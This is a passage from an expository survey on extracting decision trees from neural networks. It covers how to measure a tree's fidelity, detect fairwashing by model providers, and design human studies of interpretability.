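| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree performed best on seven of the eight datasets and worse than the linear model on Ames housing. Ordinary trees also outperformed the linear model on six. Even the best surrogate failed to capture almost half of the variation on the wine data, so a local explanation is not necessarily faithful.

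The neural tree's explanations vary more between runs than an ordinary tree's. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so explaining the same case twice can give two different lists of important features. On the digits data, the average similarity between such lists was 0.96 for ordinary trees and 0.82 for neural trees, where 1 means the features have the same relative weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That might help a researcher who runs the method many times and keeps the best result, but a refused applicant who receives one explanation can't choose among several, and another run might have stressed a different reason.

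They also write that a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf. However, a single path omits part of the computation, because the softened tree blends the values of several leaves. In their formulation, features range from 0 to 1 and each split initially passes on $\tanh(x - \text{threshold})$. This value never exceeds 0.76, so before fine-tuning no case goes entirely to one side.

### Tests on concepts instead of pixels and words

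The features discussed so far, such as income, have mostly had a meaning that people recognise. A single pixel has no such meaning, and shifting a photograph slightly can change the result of a pixel test without changing what the photograph shows. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) gives the example of recognising a police vehicle, where a wheel or a police logo is more informative to a person than an edge or a surface.

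Their method, TreeICE, looks for such concepts in the later layers of an image network, where units respond to larger parts of a picture. It breaks a layer's activity down into a few recurring patterns, each present in an image in some non-negative amount. These amounts become the features of a decision tree that imitates the network. An earlier method, ICE, found its concepts the same way but fed them to a linear model. In experiments with people, Mutahar and Miller found TreeICE more interpretable than ICE.

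*ConceptTree* (2026) applies the idea to robots that carry out tasks such as heating bread. In trees of up to seven levels, a decision used about three or four tests on named concepts on average. On three tasks, the trees used fewer concepts than a sparse linear model, which gives most concepts no weight. The paper treats these counts as evidence that trees are the better choice for interpretable decisions, although the counts measure only size.

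A concept tree explains only the last part of the decision. It can show that the network relied on a wheel and a logo to answer "police vehicle", but not how the network got from pixels to "wheel". If the pattern labelled "wheel" also responds to round road signs, the tree looks sensible but misleads the reader.

Words seem more promising than pixels because each has a meaning, though that meaning depends on context. "Bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" and in its favour in "not bad at all". In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much context matters for text classifiers fine-tuned from small language models. On six yes/no tasks, including spam, film reviews and sarcasm, rules based on the presence of 16 words agreed with the classifiers on an average of 71.7 percent of texts.

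Gao and colleagues then replaced the words in the text with signals inside the classifier. Their method names each signal by translating the numbers in the classifier's middle layers into the closest vocabulary words, such as "cash" or "worse". Scores based on 16 of these signals agreed with the classifiers on 88.8 percent of texts, ranging from 75.0 percent on sarcasm to 98.3 percent on spam. Rules with at most five conditions joined by "and" and "or", which one could redraw as small trees, averaged 86.0 percent agreement.

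The signals' names can mislead, because when a signal was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8 percent of the time. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the signal "amazing" is on because of "soooo". The fidelity figure also doesn't show that the scores capture what is specific to the classifier. When Gao and colleagues kept the same signals but fitted their weights to the true labels, agreement with the classifier was practically the same, at 88.7 percent. On 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the scores fitted to imitate the classifiers repeated only 66.2 percent of the errors.

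*ACT* (2025) also makes the tests readable, by using a yes/no question in plain language at each node, such as "Does the reviewer recommend the film?" A language model answers the question for each text. The tree learns from the true labels, so it is a standalone classifier rather than a surrogate. People can read the questions but can't see how the language model arrives at its answers.

### Trees from language models

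Several recent papers use language models to write decision trees. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) prompts the model with an example tree for iris flowers and the feature names for a new task. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, build the tree step by step as CART does, but take the probabilities for each split from the language model instead of from training cases. Their trees were competitive with trees trained on data. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) collects individual rules from the model and uses statistical methods to arrange them into a tree. *Talking Trees* (2025) uses language-model agents to build and then improve a tree, though single trees of this kind did not outperform black-box foundation models.

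All four works concern tabular data, and none of these trees is a surrogate, meaning a model fitted to another model's decisions. A language model could write a tree that grants loans by income and then decide differently when given an actual application. Checking this would require comparing the model's decisions on many applications with the tree's. The trees do inherit the language model's general knowledge and, as *From Prompts to Trees* warns, its biases.

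*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) comes closer to extraction. It starts from records of a language-model agent repeatedly doing the same kind of task. Another language model tidies up each recorded step, and the method splits the resulting sentences into parts such as subject, verb and object. Each part becomes a yes/no feature, and an ordinary CART tree learns to predict from these features which group a run's final answer belongs to. The method uses the tree to write corrections for the agent only if the tree scores at least 0.6 macro-F1 on held-out runs. This is a low bar for an explanation, but it may be enough for finding a useful correction.

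Other work on imitating language models uses linear surrogates. *LAMP* (2025) fits one around a single decision, starting from the language model's own explanation. Its tests cover film reviews, prompts that only appear harmful, hate speech and gastroenterology diagnoses. Like the text classifiers and the agent records, these tasks suit a simple surrogate because they have a limited set of answers. A tree needs an answer for each leaf, and an essay or a program is harder to reduce to one.

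In *Pando* (2026), researchers instead choose decision trees for decisions such as whether to buy a car, then train language models to follow them. Since the researchers know which of ten fields each tree uses, they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right ones. They do not claim that language models store their policies as trees. Each tree uses at most four fields, so a method that identifies those fields might still fail on a decision that depends on many more.

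## Checking that the tree matches the network

Whichever method produced a tree, its fidelity has to be measured on cases that weren't used to build it. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a black box on half of each dataset and a surrogate on another 30 percent. They used 10 percent to choose the surrogate's settings and the last 10 percent to test both models. Even with separate test data, a single fidelity percentage doesn't show where the two models disagree.

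### Comparing the tree with a single leaf

If a network refuses 90 percent of loan applications, a tree with one leaf that reads "refuse" has a fidelity of 90 percent. It tests nothing and explains nothing. Any fidelity figure therefore needs a baseline, and Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds one into the score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

Here $D(g,f)$ is the mismatch between the surrogate $g$ and the network $f$, and $D(r,f)$ is the mismatch between a simple reference $r$ and the network. Burger measures mismatch by the squared difference between predicted probabilities. For yes/no answers, this is the share of cases on which the two disagree. If the reference is a single leaf that disagrees with the network on 10 percent of cases, a tree with 95 percent fidelity has a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, because it disagrees with the network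 half as often as the leaf does. A skill of zero means the tree matches the network no better than the leaf does.

Some networks give the same answer for almost every input. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a network to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam while keeping the predicted pass rates of racial groups almost equal. It predicted "pass" for over 99 percent of students, so a tree with a single leaf would have matched it almost perfectly.

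Counting the mismatches separately for each answer shows what the tree gets wrong. Suppose the tree with 95 percent fidelity produces these counts on 1,000 applications:

| | Tree grants | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network grants | 60 | 40 |
| Network refuses | 10 | 890 |

The tree misses 40 percent of the loans that the network would grant. F1, which Bastani and colleagues used for tasks with two classes, reflects these misses when "grant" is the positive answer. The tree then scores 0.71 and the single leaf scores 0. The rarer answer should be the positive one, because the single leaf scores 0.95 when "refuse" is positive.

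A tree of the same size trained on the true outcomes is a tougher baseline. If it agrees with the network as often as the extracted tree does, querying the network did not improve the match. In Gao and colleagues' comparison for text classifiers, the two kinds of surrogate differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

### How many test cases are enough

A fidelity of 95 percent measured on 200 cases is only an estimate. The usual 95 percent margin for a fidelity $F$ measured on $n$ independent cases is

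$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

which gives about 3 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be 92 or 98. Getting the margin down to one point takes about 1,800 cases. These cases don't need known outcomes, since the network supplies the answers, so a bank with a large archive of applications can afford thousands.

The formula fails when the tree and the network agree on every test case, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. A tree that disagrees with the network on 1.5 percent of applicants would still match it on every case in a sample of 200 about 5 percent of the time.

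### Fidelity for different groups

A tree whose output differs from the network's on 50 of 1,000 people has 95 percent fidelity overall, even if those 50 people make up an entire group, for which its fidelity is zero.

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for milder versions of this in four datasets, using shallow trees that imitated neural networks. On the law school data, which has five racial groups, fidelity for the worst-served group was 11.5 points below the average. Fidelity differed between men and women by 3.4 points on census income data and by 2.0 points on data about deaths in intensive care. On the data about reoffending, it differed between two racial groups by 2.3 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, so an auditor who checks only minorities can miss it.

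Giving every group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reliably close the gaps. Fidelity is also hard to measure for small groups. With 50 people and 95 percent fidelity, the margin of error is 6 points either way, so an auditor may need to collect extra cases from a small group before concluding that the tree matches the network less closely for that group.

### Fidelity depends on the test cases

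Overall fidelity is an average weighted by how common each kind of case is in the test data. Suppose a tree agrees with a bank's network on 99 percent of salaried applicants and 80 percent of self-employed ones. If 5 percent of applicants are self-employed, overall fidelity is 98 percent. If the bank then opens a branch where 40 percent are self-employed, fidelity there is 91 percent, although neither the tree nor the network has changed.

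Burger shows how far such an average can mislead. Its experiment used a network that separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and fitted a local surrogate around each of 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Only 4.3 percent of the test cases lay close to the point their surrogate was meant to explain. Average skill was 0.74 over all test cases but 0.26 over the close ones. The surrogates were logistic models rather than trees, but a global tree can have the same weakness around borderline applicants. Reporting fidelity separately for applicants whose scores lie near 0.5 would reveal it.

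Inputs can also shift after the test. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network and a linear surrogate on California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range. Within that range, the $R^2$ between the surrogate's outputs and the network's, used as the measure of fidelity, was about 0.65. It fell to 0.29 for the tenth of the data with the lowest incomes and stayed at about 0.65 for the tenth with the highest. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to strongly nonlinear behaviour of the network at low incomes. That may be right, but $R^2$ divides the mismatch by the spread of the network's outputs, so the same mismatch in dollars gives a lower score if predicted prices in poor areas lie close together.

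A shift in the data does not always lower fidelity. Craven's elevator tree agreed with its network slightly more often under two new traffic patterns than under the original one. Because it is hard to predict whether a shift will raise or lower fidelity, anyone who keeps using a surrogate should measure its fidelity again on recent cases.

Some generated test cases may also describe people who could not exist. Burger added bell-curve noise to five numerical features in census records, and about 73 percent of the resulting people broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. The rate is this high because, for a person with neither, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so three copies in four have at least one impossible value. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. A tree could match a network on thousands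 of such cases without matching it on real people, so the main test should use real cases.

### The same answers for different reasons

A tree can have high fidelity on real cases in every group and still use different features from the network. For example, if the network approves loans for people with high incomes and the tree approves them for people who pay high rent, their decisions may rarely differ, and testing more cases of the same kind will not reveal that they use different features.

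Someone who can query the network can separate the two features by changing only the rent of real applicants and sending the altered cases to both models. Each time, the tree's answer changes and the network's stays the same. This exposes the tree's mistake, even though the altered applicants are less typical than the real ones.

The test is of little use for some features. In a breast-cancer dataset that Burger examined, the radius and perimeter of a tumour's cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.998. When Burger varied the two independently, a detector tuned to flag about a tenth of real cases flagged 66 percent of the generated ones, compared with 12 percent when the noise preserved the correlation. The network's behaviour on such strange inputs is weak evidence of how it behaves on real patients' data, and it hardly matters to a doctor which of the two measurements the network uses. It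 does matter whether a bail model uses race or the number of earlier arrests, and those two features are loosely enough related that an auditor can find or construct realistic cases where they diverge.

Fidelity can also stay the same while the explanation changes. In another of Burger's experiments, linear surrogates explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people. Shuffling feature values between the cases used for fitting hardly affected how well the surrogates matched the forest on real neighbouring cases, but the most important feature changed for 16 to 20 percent of the people. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it for 8 percent.

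### Extracting the tree again

Trees vary between runs too, because most extraction algorithms generate their queries at random. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest with their own algorithm and ten with the older born-again method. For each pair of trees from the same method, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and the same threshold. The averages were:

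| Sample size | Bastani and colleagues' method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

This measure is strict because it counts "age at most 50" and "age at most 51" as different tests, and a change near the root usually alters everything below it. Two trees with little overlap can therefore still give nearly the same answers. Even so, in a tree with 15 tests, an overlap of 0.67 means that a second extraction would typically change about five of them, and a person who sees only one tree cannot tell which five.

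If a tree's root tests age, readers can safely conclude that the forest relies mainly on age only if age keeps appearing at the root in repeated extractions. Readers would benefit from seeing, next to each test, how many of ten extractions contained it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a tree that is supposed to explain another model, whose tests have to be reproducible, from one that replaces the model and makes the decisions. In the second case, the tree's path is the reason for a decision even if chance helped to shape the tree.

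Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, turn this into a test that works for any kind of surrogate. For trees, they grow many candidates from different generated samples and group those that use the same features in the same places. They pick the candidate that best matches the black box, and then estimate the chance that a fresh sample would favour a tree from another group. If $d$ is the difference in average mismatch between the best tree and a rival, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference from case to case, the number of queries must exceed

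$$n = \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95 percent certainty. Suppose the best tree alone matches the network on 2 percent of cases and a rival alone matches it on 1.5 percent, while on all other cases they do equally well. Then $d$ is 0.005, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.035, and the formula asks for about 7,600 queries. With many rivals the number is larger, because the chances of picking each of them add up. Deeper trees have more rivals, and some rivals are almost exactly as good as the best tree, so the procedure also needs an upper limit on queries. If it reaches the limit, it returns the best tree so far without the guarantee.

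More queries cannot remove the variation that comes from the network itself. A network trained on a different sample of past loans would behave somewhat differently, and so would its tree. An auditor who is checking only the network that the bank uses can ignore this variation. But a scientist who reads the tree to learn about borrowers should retrain the network several times, build a tree from each version, and see which tests keep appearing.

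### A surrogate that matches the network but predicts poorly

Eshbaugh's linearity score is the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and those of the linear model that best imitates them. As a sanity check, Eshbaugh trained a network on a wavy curve, $y = x \sin x$, with some noise. The network fitted the curve well, but no straight line could imitate the network, so the score was about zero.

The score was 0.92 on medical insurance cost data, so the surrogate matched the network closely. The table shows how well each model predicted the true costs.

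| Model | $R^2$ with true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate left 8 percent of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. The network's $R^2$ was only 9 points higher than the ordinary linear model's, so most of that advantage could be lost in the unexplained 8 percent. Some loss was unavoidable because ordinary regression already finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its data. A linear surrogate is therefore unlikely to beat the ordinary model's $R^2$ of 0.78, however closely it matches the network.

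The drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If all these figures came from one large sample and both linear models fitted it as well as possible, the 0.11 difference between their scores would be error in the network that a linear formula could correct. Adding that formula to the network would raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. A trained network is unlikely to have so much easily corrected error, so a small test set or an imperfectly fitted surrogate probably accounts for some of the gap.

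The house-price results show that fidelity and accuracy can also vary independently. For the middle incomes, the surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52. For the highest incomes, it was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.84 against 0.93. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups.

This result is a reason to doubt what a surrogate suggests about what drives insurance costs, or about why the network predicts them better than a simple model does. It doesn't weaken the case for using a surrogate to audit a network, because the surrogate is supposed to copy the network's mistakes too.

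Trees can do better than Eshbaugh's linear surrogates here, because they can express interactions between features. Craven and Shavlik's figures for TREPAN allow a rough check. On heart disease, the networks were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5 and TREPAN's trees were 10.8 points more accurate, so the trees kept 80 percent of the networks' advantage. They kept about half of it on promoters and voting, and 29 percent on protein coding. Fidelity was highest on voting, at 95.9 percent, so the tree with the highest fidelity was not the one that kept the most of its network's advantage. Researchers who want to learn about the subject matter from a surrogate should report the share of the advantage it keeps alongside its fidelity. Those who only want an accurate simple model can follow Rudin's advice and train one directly.

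### Surrogates that hide unfair decisions

Many surrogates can match a network about equally well, so a dishonest company can choose the most flattering one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed that a surrogate can agree with an unfair black box on most cases and still look considerably fairer.

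High fidelity does not prevent this. Suppose a network grants loans to 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and a surrogate tree grants them to 50 percent of each. The tree can do this by refusing 10 percent of the men, all of whom the network accepts, and accepting 10 percent of the women, all of whom the network refuses. Its fidelity is then 90 percent for both groups, so even comparing fidelity between them does not reveal the problem. The direction of the mismatches does. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the difference between the two models' gaps in approval rates equals the difference between the groups' average errors, when errors in opposite directions have opposite signs. Here the average errors are −10 points for men and +10 for women, which accounts for the 20-point gap missing from the tree.

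Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, built a detector on this principle. It measures how often the surrogate accepts people the black box accepts, and how often it accepts people the black box refuses. In the loan example, among applicants the network accepts, the tree accepts 83 percent of the men and all of the women. Among those the network refuses, the tree accepts none of the men and 17 percent of the women. The detector raises an alarm when these rates differ too much between groups. It needs only the surrogate and the decisions people received, so the company doesn't have to hand over its model.

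Surrogates built honestly also understate unfairness. If a tree copies 90 percent of the network's acceptances and 90 percent of its refusals in both groups, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that some understatement is unavoidable for an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates, so the detector has to tolerate small differences. In one test on COMPAS data, the black box had a gap of 21.4 points between racial groups, but a lenient threshold allowed a company that knew about the detector to present a surrogate with no gap. When the threshold was halved, the surrogate had to show a gap of at least 10.7 points. An auditor who has the network's decisions and knows each person's group can avoid the problem by calculating the network's gap directly.

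Testing a surrogate on new cases does not reliably expose the deception. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading surrogates had similar fidelity on people they had not been tailored to. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If it runs from almost none to a great deal, a single fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the black box is fair. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers have proposed several detection strategies, but these cannot, in general, eliminate fairwashing.

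All these checks assume that the company's answers come from the network it really uses. A company that notices an audit could falsify its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the company labels a large set of cases without learning which of them the auditor will use. To hide unfairness, the company would have to falsify many more answers, so the auditor would be more likely to catch it.

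## How to test whether people understand a tree

Testing whether people understand a tree requires an experiment with people, because the fidelity checks can be done without anyone reading the tree. Most research on explanations does not include such an experiment.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar phrase. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253. They judged 16 to be off topic and found no test with people in another 109. The remaining 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, included such a test.

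The true share is probably higher, because the researchers read only the 253 papers. The second search looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before one of a few words such as "test" or "interview". "Study" was not one of those words, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not match. For example, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, and their abstract mentions this but uses none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues concede that their search is imprecise, but point out that even ten times as many human studies would bring the share to only 7 percent.

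Counts based on reading every paper are higher. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22 percent included a user study and 33 percent offered only examples that looked convincing. Domain experts took part in 23 percent of the user studies, so only about 5 percent of the papers included a test with experts.

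In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Keane, Kenny and colleagues looked at 100 methods that tell people what change would have reversed a decision. They found 25 papers that tested their own method on people (21 percent, according to the abstract) and only 7 that compared it with another method. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found 121 user studies in a single subfield, almost as many as Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature.

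One in five is therefore a better estimate than one in 140 for papers that propose a new method. Some of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 do not report how many people took part, and many only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

### Questions that measure understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they define it by what people can do with the tree. The table gives one question for each of five common tasks, all about the loan tree from the beginning.

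| Task | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | An applicant has a clean credit history, an income of 24,000 and a second earner. What does the tree decide? | Grant |
| Verify a statement | True or false: the tree refuses everyone without a clean credit history. | True |
| Answer a what-if question | An applicant with a clean history, an income of 35,000 and no second earner gets the loan. Would the decision change if the income were 28,000? | Yes |
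| Find what would change the outcome | The tree refuses an applicant with a clean history, an income of 24,000 and no second earner. Name one change that would reverse this. | An income of at least 30,000, or a second earner |
| Discover a pattern | For which applicants does a second earner make a difference? | Those with a clean history and an income below 30,000 |

A reader can answer a simulation question by following one path through the tree, but discovering the pattern requires comparing several branches, which is closer to what an auditor does. A study that uses only simulation questions therefore can't show that people understand the whole tree.

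Papers use different names for the tasks. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, call the what-if question "counterfactual", while others use that word for finding a change that reverses the outcome. In the 2019 paper's verification task, which also concerns a single case, the participant checks whether a suggested answer agrees with the explanation.

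Theoretical work has paid the most attention to simulation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that for trees, this could depend on either the size of the whole tree or the length of one path. These can differ widely. The tree for the odd-number rule, for example, has 1,024 leaves, but each path has only ten tests. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

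With a surrogate, the researcher also has to decide whether people should predict the tree's output or the network's. If participants predict the tree's output with the tree in front of them, their score measures whether they can read it. If they study the tree and then predict the network's output, their score also depends on the tree's fidelity to the network.

### Three levels of evaluation

The most realistic test of an explanation is to have its intended users do their actual work with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this application-grounded evaluation. For the loan tree, it could mean giving loan officers the network's recommendations, with or without the tree, and counting how many of the network's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a person.

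Human-grounded evaluation tests people, usually non-experts, on simplified tasks such as the five questions in the table. These studies are cheaper and can recruit many more people, but the researchers have to assume that the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of nodes in the tree, as a proxy for how good the explanation is, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measure is a good one. Craven and Shavlik had run no such experiment to support their use of tree size.

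Researchers have recently tried to save money by replacing human participants with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. They chose test cases so that the classifiers were wrong on half of them, so a language model that always gave the correct class would score 50 percent. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 70 percent. It must have reproduced many of the classifiers' mistakes without any explanation, and adding explanations barely changed its predictions.

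When the class names were hidden, the best-scoring "explanation" just revealed which name belonged to which class and contained no information about how the classifier worked. A language model's score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of how good an explanation is, and even weaker evidence of whether people understand it.

People can take the same shortcut. If a network is right about 90 percent of loans and participants can recognise a good borrower themselves, they can predict most of its decisions without looking at the tree. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, which is good advice for studies with people too.

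### Designing a controlled study

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison condition. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, ran an experiment on a system that recommends restaurants to groups of friends. Participants who read a written explanation of its recommendations later predicted 81 percent of new ones correctly, but participants who had received no explanation got 73 percent right, because they had seen the friends' ratings and the earlier recommendations. The comparison also has to be fair. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared a new method with an explanation containing grammatical errors or logical flaws.

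Researchers can give each condition to a different group or have every participant try all of them. With separate groups, they assign people at random so that the quicker readers don't all end up in one group. Waterschoot and Tintarev randomly divided 271 people among nine combinations of explanation and recommendation rule.

Comparing each person's scores across models takes fewer participants than comparing different groups of people, because a person's skill affects all of their scores. But people improve with practice, so the order of the models has to vary. Slack and colleagues gave everyone a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) in random order, and never gave anyone the same dataset twice.

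The statistical test also has to suit the study design. When the same people answer questions about two models, a paired test focuses on the people who answered correctly for one model and incorrectly for the other. Slack and colleagues used a test for separate groups, even though the same 930 people answered questions about all three models.

Prior knowledge can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. Most people would guess that a bank refuses applicants with bad credit histories, so someone who answers correctly about the loan tree may not have read it. Lage and colleagues avoided this by giving participants rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien. Each question was about a different alien, so that nothing learned from one would help with the next. Slack and colleagues used artificial data with features called *a*, *b* and so on. These precautions make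 it easier to tell what caused the result, but they exclude knowledge that a loan officer would use at work, so a tree that does well with invented features still needs a test in its real setting.

The score people would get by guessing also matters. Like the tree with a single leaf, someone who always answers "refuse" scores well if the tree refuses most of the applicants in the test. Slack and colleagues therefore chose cases so that half the correct answers were "yes" and the what-if change reversed the model's answer half the time.

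Questions with different numbers of options have different guessing rates. If people who do not know the answer choose at random among the options, the share who do know is

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $g$ is the guessing rate. In the restaurant study, people without an explanation got 73 percent of the simulation questions right and 82 percent of the questions about whether a recommendation was an error. The error questions had two options, and the simulation questions had at least four. With guessing rates of 50 and 25 percent, $k$ is 64 percent for both, so the error questions may have been no easier. Finding a change that would alter the recommendation was harder, with 52 percent correct. If those questions also had four options, $k$ is 36 percent.

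Online participants sometimes click through a survey just to get paid. To catch them, Slack and colleagues included a simple addition problem and asked people at the end whether they had really tried, promising to pay them either way. They kept 930 of the 1,000. Lage and colleagues were stricter and kept only people who answered all three questions in a practice set correctly. They also excluded a few who took too long over a question, which left 367 of 900. They acknowledge that this may have raised the accuracy rates, since everyone who remained could already do the task reasonably well. Researchers should apply such a filter before assigning people to conditions. Otherwise, it could remove more of the weakest readers from the group given a confusing explanation and so raise that group's average.

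Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the results for a flattering comparison. Slack and colleagues registered two main hypotheses and listed two other questions as exploratory.

Even an honest researcher who runs many tests can find differences by chance. If no real differences exist, 28 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 76 percent chance ($1 - 0.95^{28}$) of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Slack and colleagues multiplied theirs by 28 because they had considered 28 tests, although their paper includes only 15.

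Finally, the participants should resemble the people who will use the tree. Of the participants Lage and colleagues kept, 93 percent lived in the United States or Canada, 61 percent were under 35, and most had a university degree. Such a sample may be acceptable for studying how people read rules in general, but it provides little evidence about experienced doctors. Suh and colleagues found that many studies recruited students, and that several of the studies with experts had only two or three. Readers often can't judge how suitable the participants were. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, only 34 of the 121 studies reported what their participants knew about AI.

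### How many people are enough

Suppose one version of a tree lets 87 percent of readers answer a question correctly and another lets 94 percent do so. The second version more than halves the errors, from 13 to 6 percent. To find this difference, a researcher gives each version to a separate group and tests at the 5 percent level, accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The researcher also wants 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is about

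$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of correct answers, $z_1$ is 1.96 for the 5 percent level and $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. This gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.1131 + 0.0564)}{0.07^2} \approx 271$$

so the study needs about 270 people per group, or 540 in total. If the researcher measures two outcomes and lowers the threshold to 2.5 percent for each, the number rises to about 330 per group.

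Few studies are this large. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers 121 studies, which had 95 participants on average, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. A study with 95 people in two equal groups would detect the difference between 87 and 94 percent only about one time in five. The observed difference would have to be at least about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, so small studies that do detect a difference tend to overestimate it.

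Asking each person several questions helps, but less than one might hope, because someone who misreads the tree once is likely to misread it again. If each person answers $m$ questions and the correlation between a person's answers is $\rho$, the answers are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 3.6 per person, so 76 people per group would be enough instead of 271. Treating all ten answers as if they came from different people would make the result look much more certain than it is.

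A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Waterschoot and Tintarev concluded that explanations did not improve understanding, but on the simulation questions, people with a written explanation scored 8 points higher than those without one. With about 90 people in each of these groups, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of 18 points.

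### Why ratings and performance can part

Asking people how well they understood an explanation is much quicker than testing them, but people who misread a tree may not notice, and may be just as confident as those who read it correctly. Trying to use the explanation can reveal the misreading. In the restaurant study, people rated their own understanding lower after answering the six test questions than before.

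Ratings may also measure something other than understanding. Lage and colleagues asked participants how easy each explanation was to use and found that ratings largely followed how long people took, while changes to the explanations had no clear effect on accuracy. They point out that people paid per task earn more per hour if they finish quickly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested five explanation methods on text and tables, found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them simulate the model.

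Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both ratings and simplified tasks. (A proxy task here is a simplified task that people carry out, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for a formal measure that needs no people.) Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and were told about an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was simulated and was wrong about six of the meals. It explained half of its judgements with photographs of four similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

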